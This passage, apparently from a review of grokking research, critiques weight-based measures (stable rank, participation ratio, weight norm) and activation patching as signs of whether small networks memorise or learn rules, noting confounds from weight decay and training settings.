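| One of 10, the other 63 equal to 1 | 1.63 | 32.7 |
| All 64 equal | 64 | 64 |

In the middle row, the stable rank is (100 + 63)/100 = 1.63, because squaring makes the small values count for little. The participation ratio is 73²/163 = 32.7, because the small values add up.

In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 networks, the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix fell step by step from networks that stored answers to networks that had learned the single operations. It stayed roughly the same across different combinations of starting weights and weight decay that led to the same type of solution, which suggests that the measure reflects the type of solution and not just the settings.

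The settings could still explain part of the pattern. A random matrix of width 400 has a stable rank of about 100, whatever the size of its entries. If a network starts with large random weights and weak decay removes little of them, its stable rank can stay high even if training has added a simple mechanism. Small starting weights leave much less randomness. A high stable rank may therefore mean that the network has stored many answers, or only that its weights still contain much of their random start. Comparing networks that have the same settings but learned different solutions would help to distinguish these explanations.

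Ali's results don't support the idea that simpler weights are always better. Ali averaged the participation ratio of the value matrices over the two layers of each network, a fifth of the way through training, and compared this average with the final accuracy on unseen pairs. The 40 runs all used the same starting scale and tested five strengths of constant weight decay, with eight random starts for each strength.

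| Weight decay coefficient | Average participation ratio | Final accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 13.7% |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 68.1% |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 92.5% |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 28.1% |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 10.5% |

Accuracy was highest at intermediate values and low at both ends, so the overall rank correlation was only 0.25. Ali concludes that the measure works as a category, with values between about 28 and 36 indicating good generalisation, and that this range would need recalibrating for other networks.

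The participation ratio falls steadily as weight decay gets stronger, so it may mainly reflect how much weight decay a network had, which the experimenter already knows. Ali also chose the range from the same 40 runs it is meant to explain. To be useful, the measure would have to predict which of the eight runs that share a weight decay generalise. Low ratios are hard to interpret as memorising, because the strong weight decay in those runs may have stopped the network from learning much of anything.

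The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues measured query matrices in trained networks, while Ali measured value matrices early in training, and the middle row of the made-up example shows that a matrix can have both a low stable rank and an intermediate participation ratio. But the two sets of results show that it isn't safe to treat simpler weights as a general sign of reasoning.

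Ali also tested whether the second layer reads from the directions the first layer writes to, as it should if one layer passes an intermediate result to the next. This measure had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on unseen pairs. The test may not have been fair, because the published formula combines the value matrix with the query matrix, whereas a layer's output depends on its value and output matrices. If the code used the same formula, the result is weak evidence about communication between the layers.

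### Shrinking weights

The simplest measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Kataria tracked it every 100 steps in 20 of the small networks behind the scaling law for grokking. Fourteen of them had a clear delay between fitting the training equations and generalising. The norm fell during the delay in all 14, to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value.

Kataria suggests that networks generalise when the ratio reaches a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. The middle half of the runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, so at least a quarter of the runs generalised above the proposed range. How fast the weights shrank after the network had fitted its training set predicted when it would generalise, but their size when it had just fitted the set did not (rank correlation 0.06).

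This is weak evidence of which strategy a network uses. Weight decay tends to shrink the weights of any network that has fitted its training set, whether or not it is learning the rule. A network whose weights shrink faster may also generalise sooner because its weight decay is stronger or its learning rate is higher. All 14 networks generalised, so there is no comparison with networks whose weights shrank while they kept memorising. The 14 were also multilayer perceptrons, and the median may differ for transformers.

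### Causal evidence and training set size

Of these methods, only activation patching changes a network's internal state on a particular question and checks whether the answer changes. The matching score has some causal support, because Wang and colleagues changed the mechanism behind it and training got faster. Probing and masking show what a network represents. Stable rank, clustering and weight norm have so far only been correlated with generalisation, and the participation ratio has not worked as a simple scale from memorising to reasoning. Patching is therefore the best choice for k-hop questions, with probes to find where to apply it. A measure of the weights is more useful for quickly comparing networks with the same settings.

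None of the studies that introduced or tested these measures reports how they change when only the training set grows. Yao and colleagues patched a network trained on one amount of data, Zhang and colleagues compared networks with different starting weights and weight decay, and Ali used the same 720 examples in every run. Kataria varied the amount of data but did not report the norm ratio separately for each amount. The closest result is from Varma and colleagues, who found that memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows, while applying the rule does not. They measured this in networks whose strategy they had already established by other means.

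Measures of the weights are also the most likely to mislead in such a comparison. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger training set brings more weight decay, which could lower the weight norm and the stable rank even if the network went on memorising. Training on shuffled answers would show how large this effect is.
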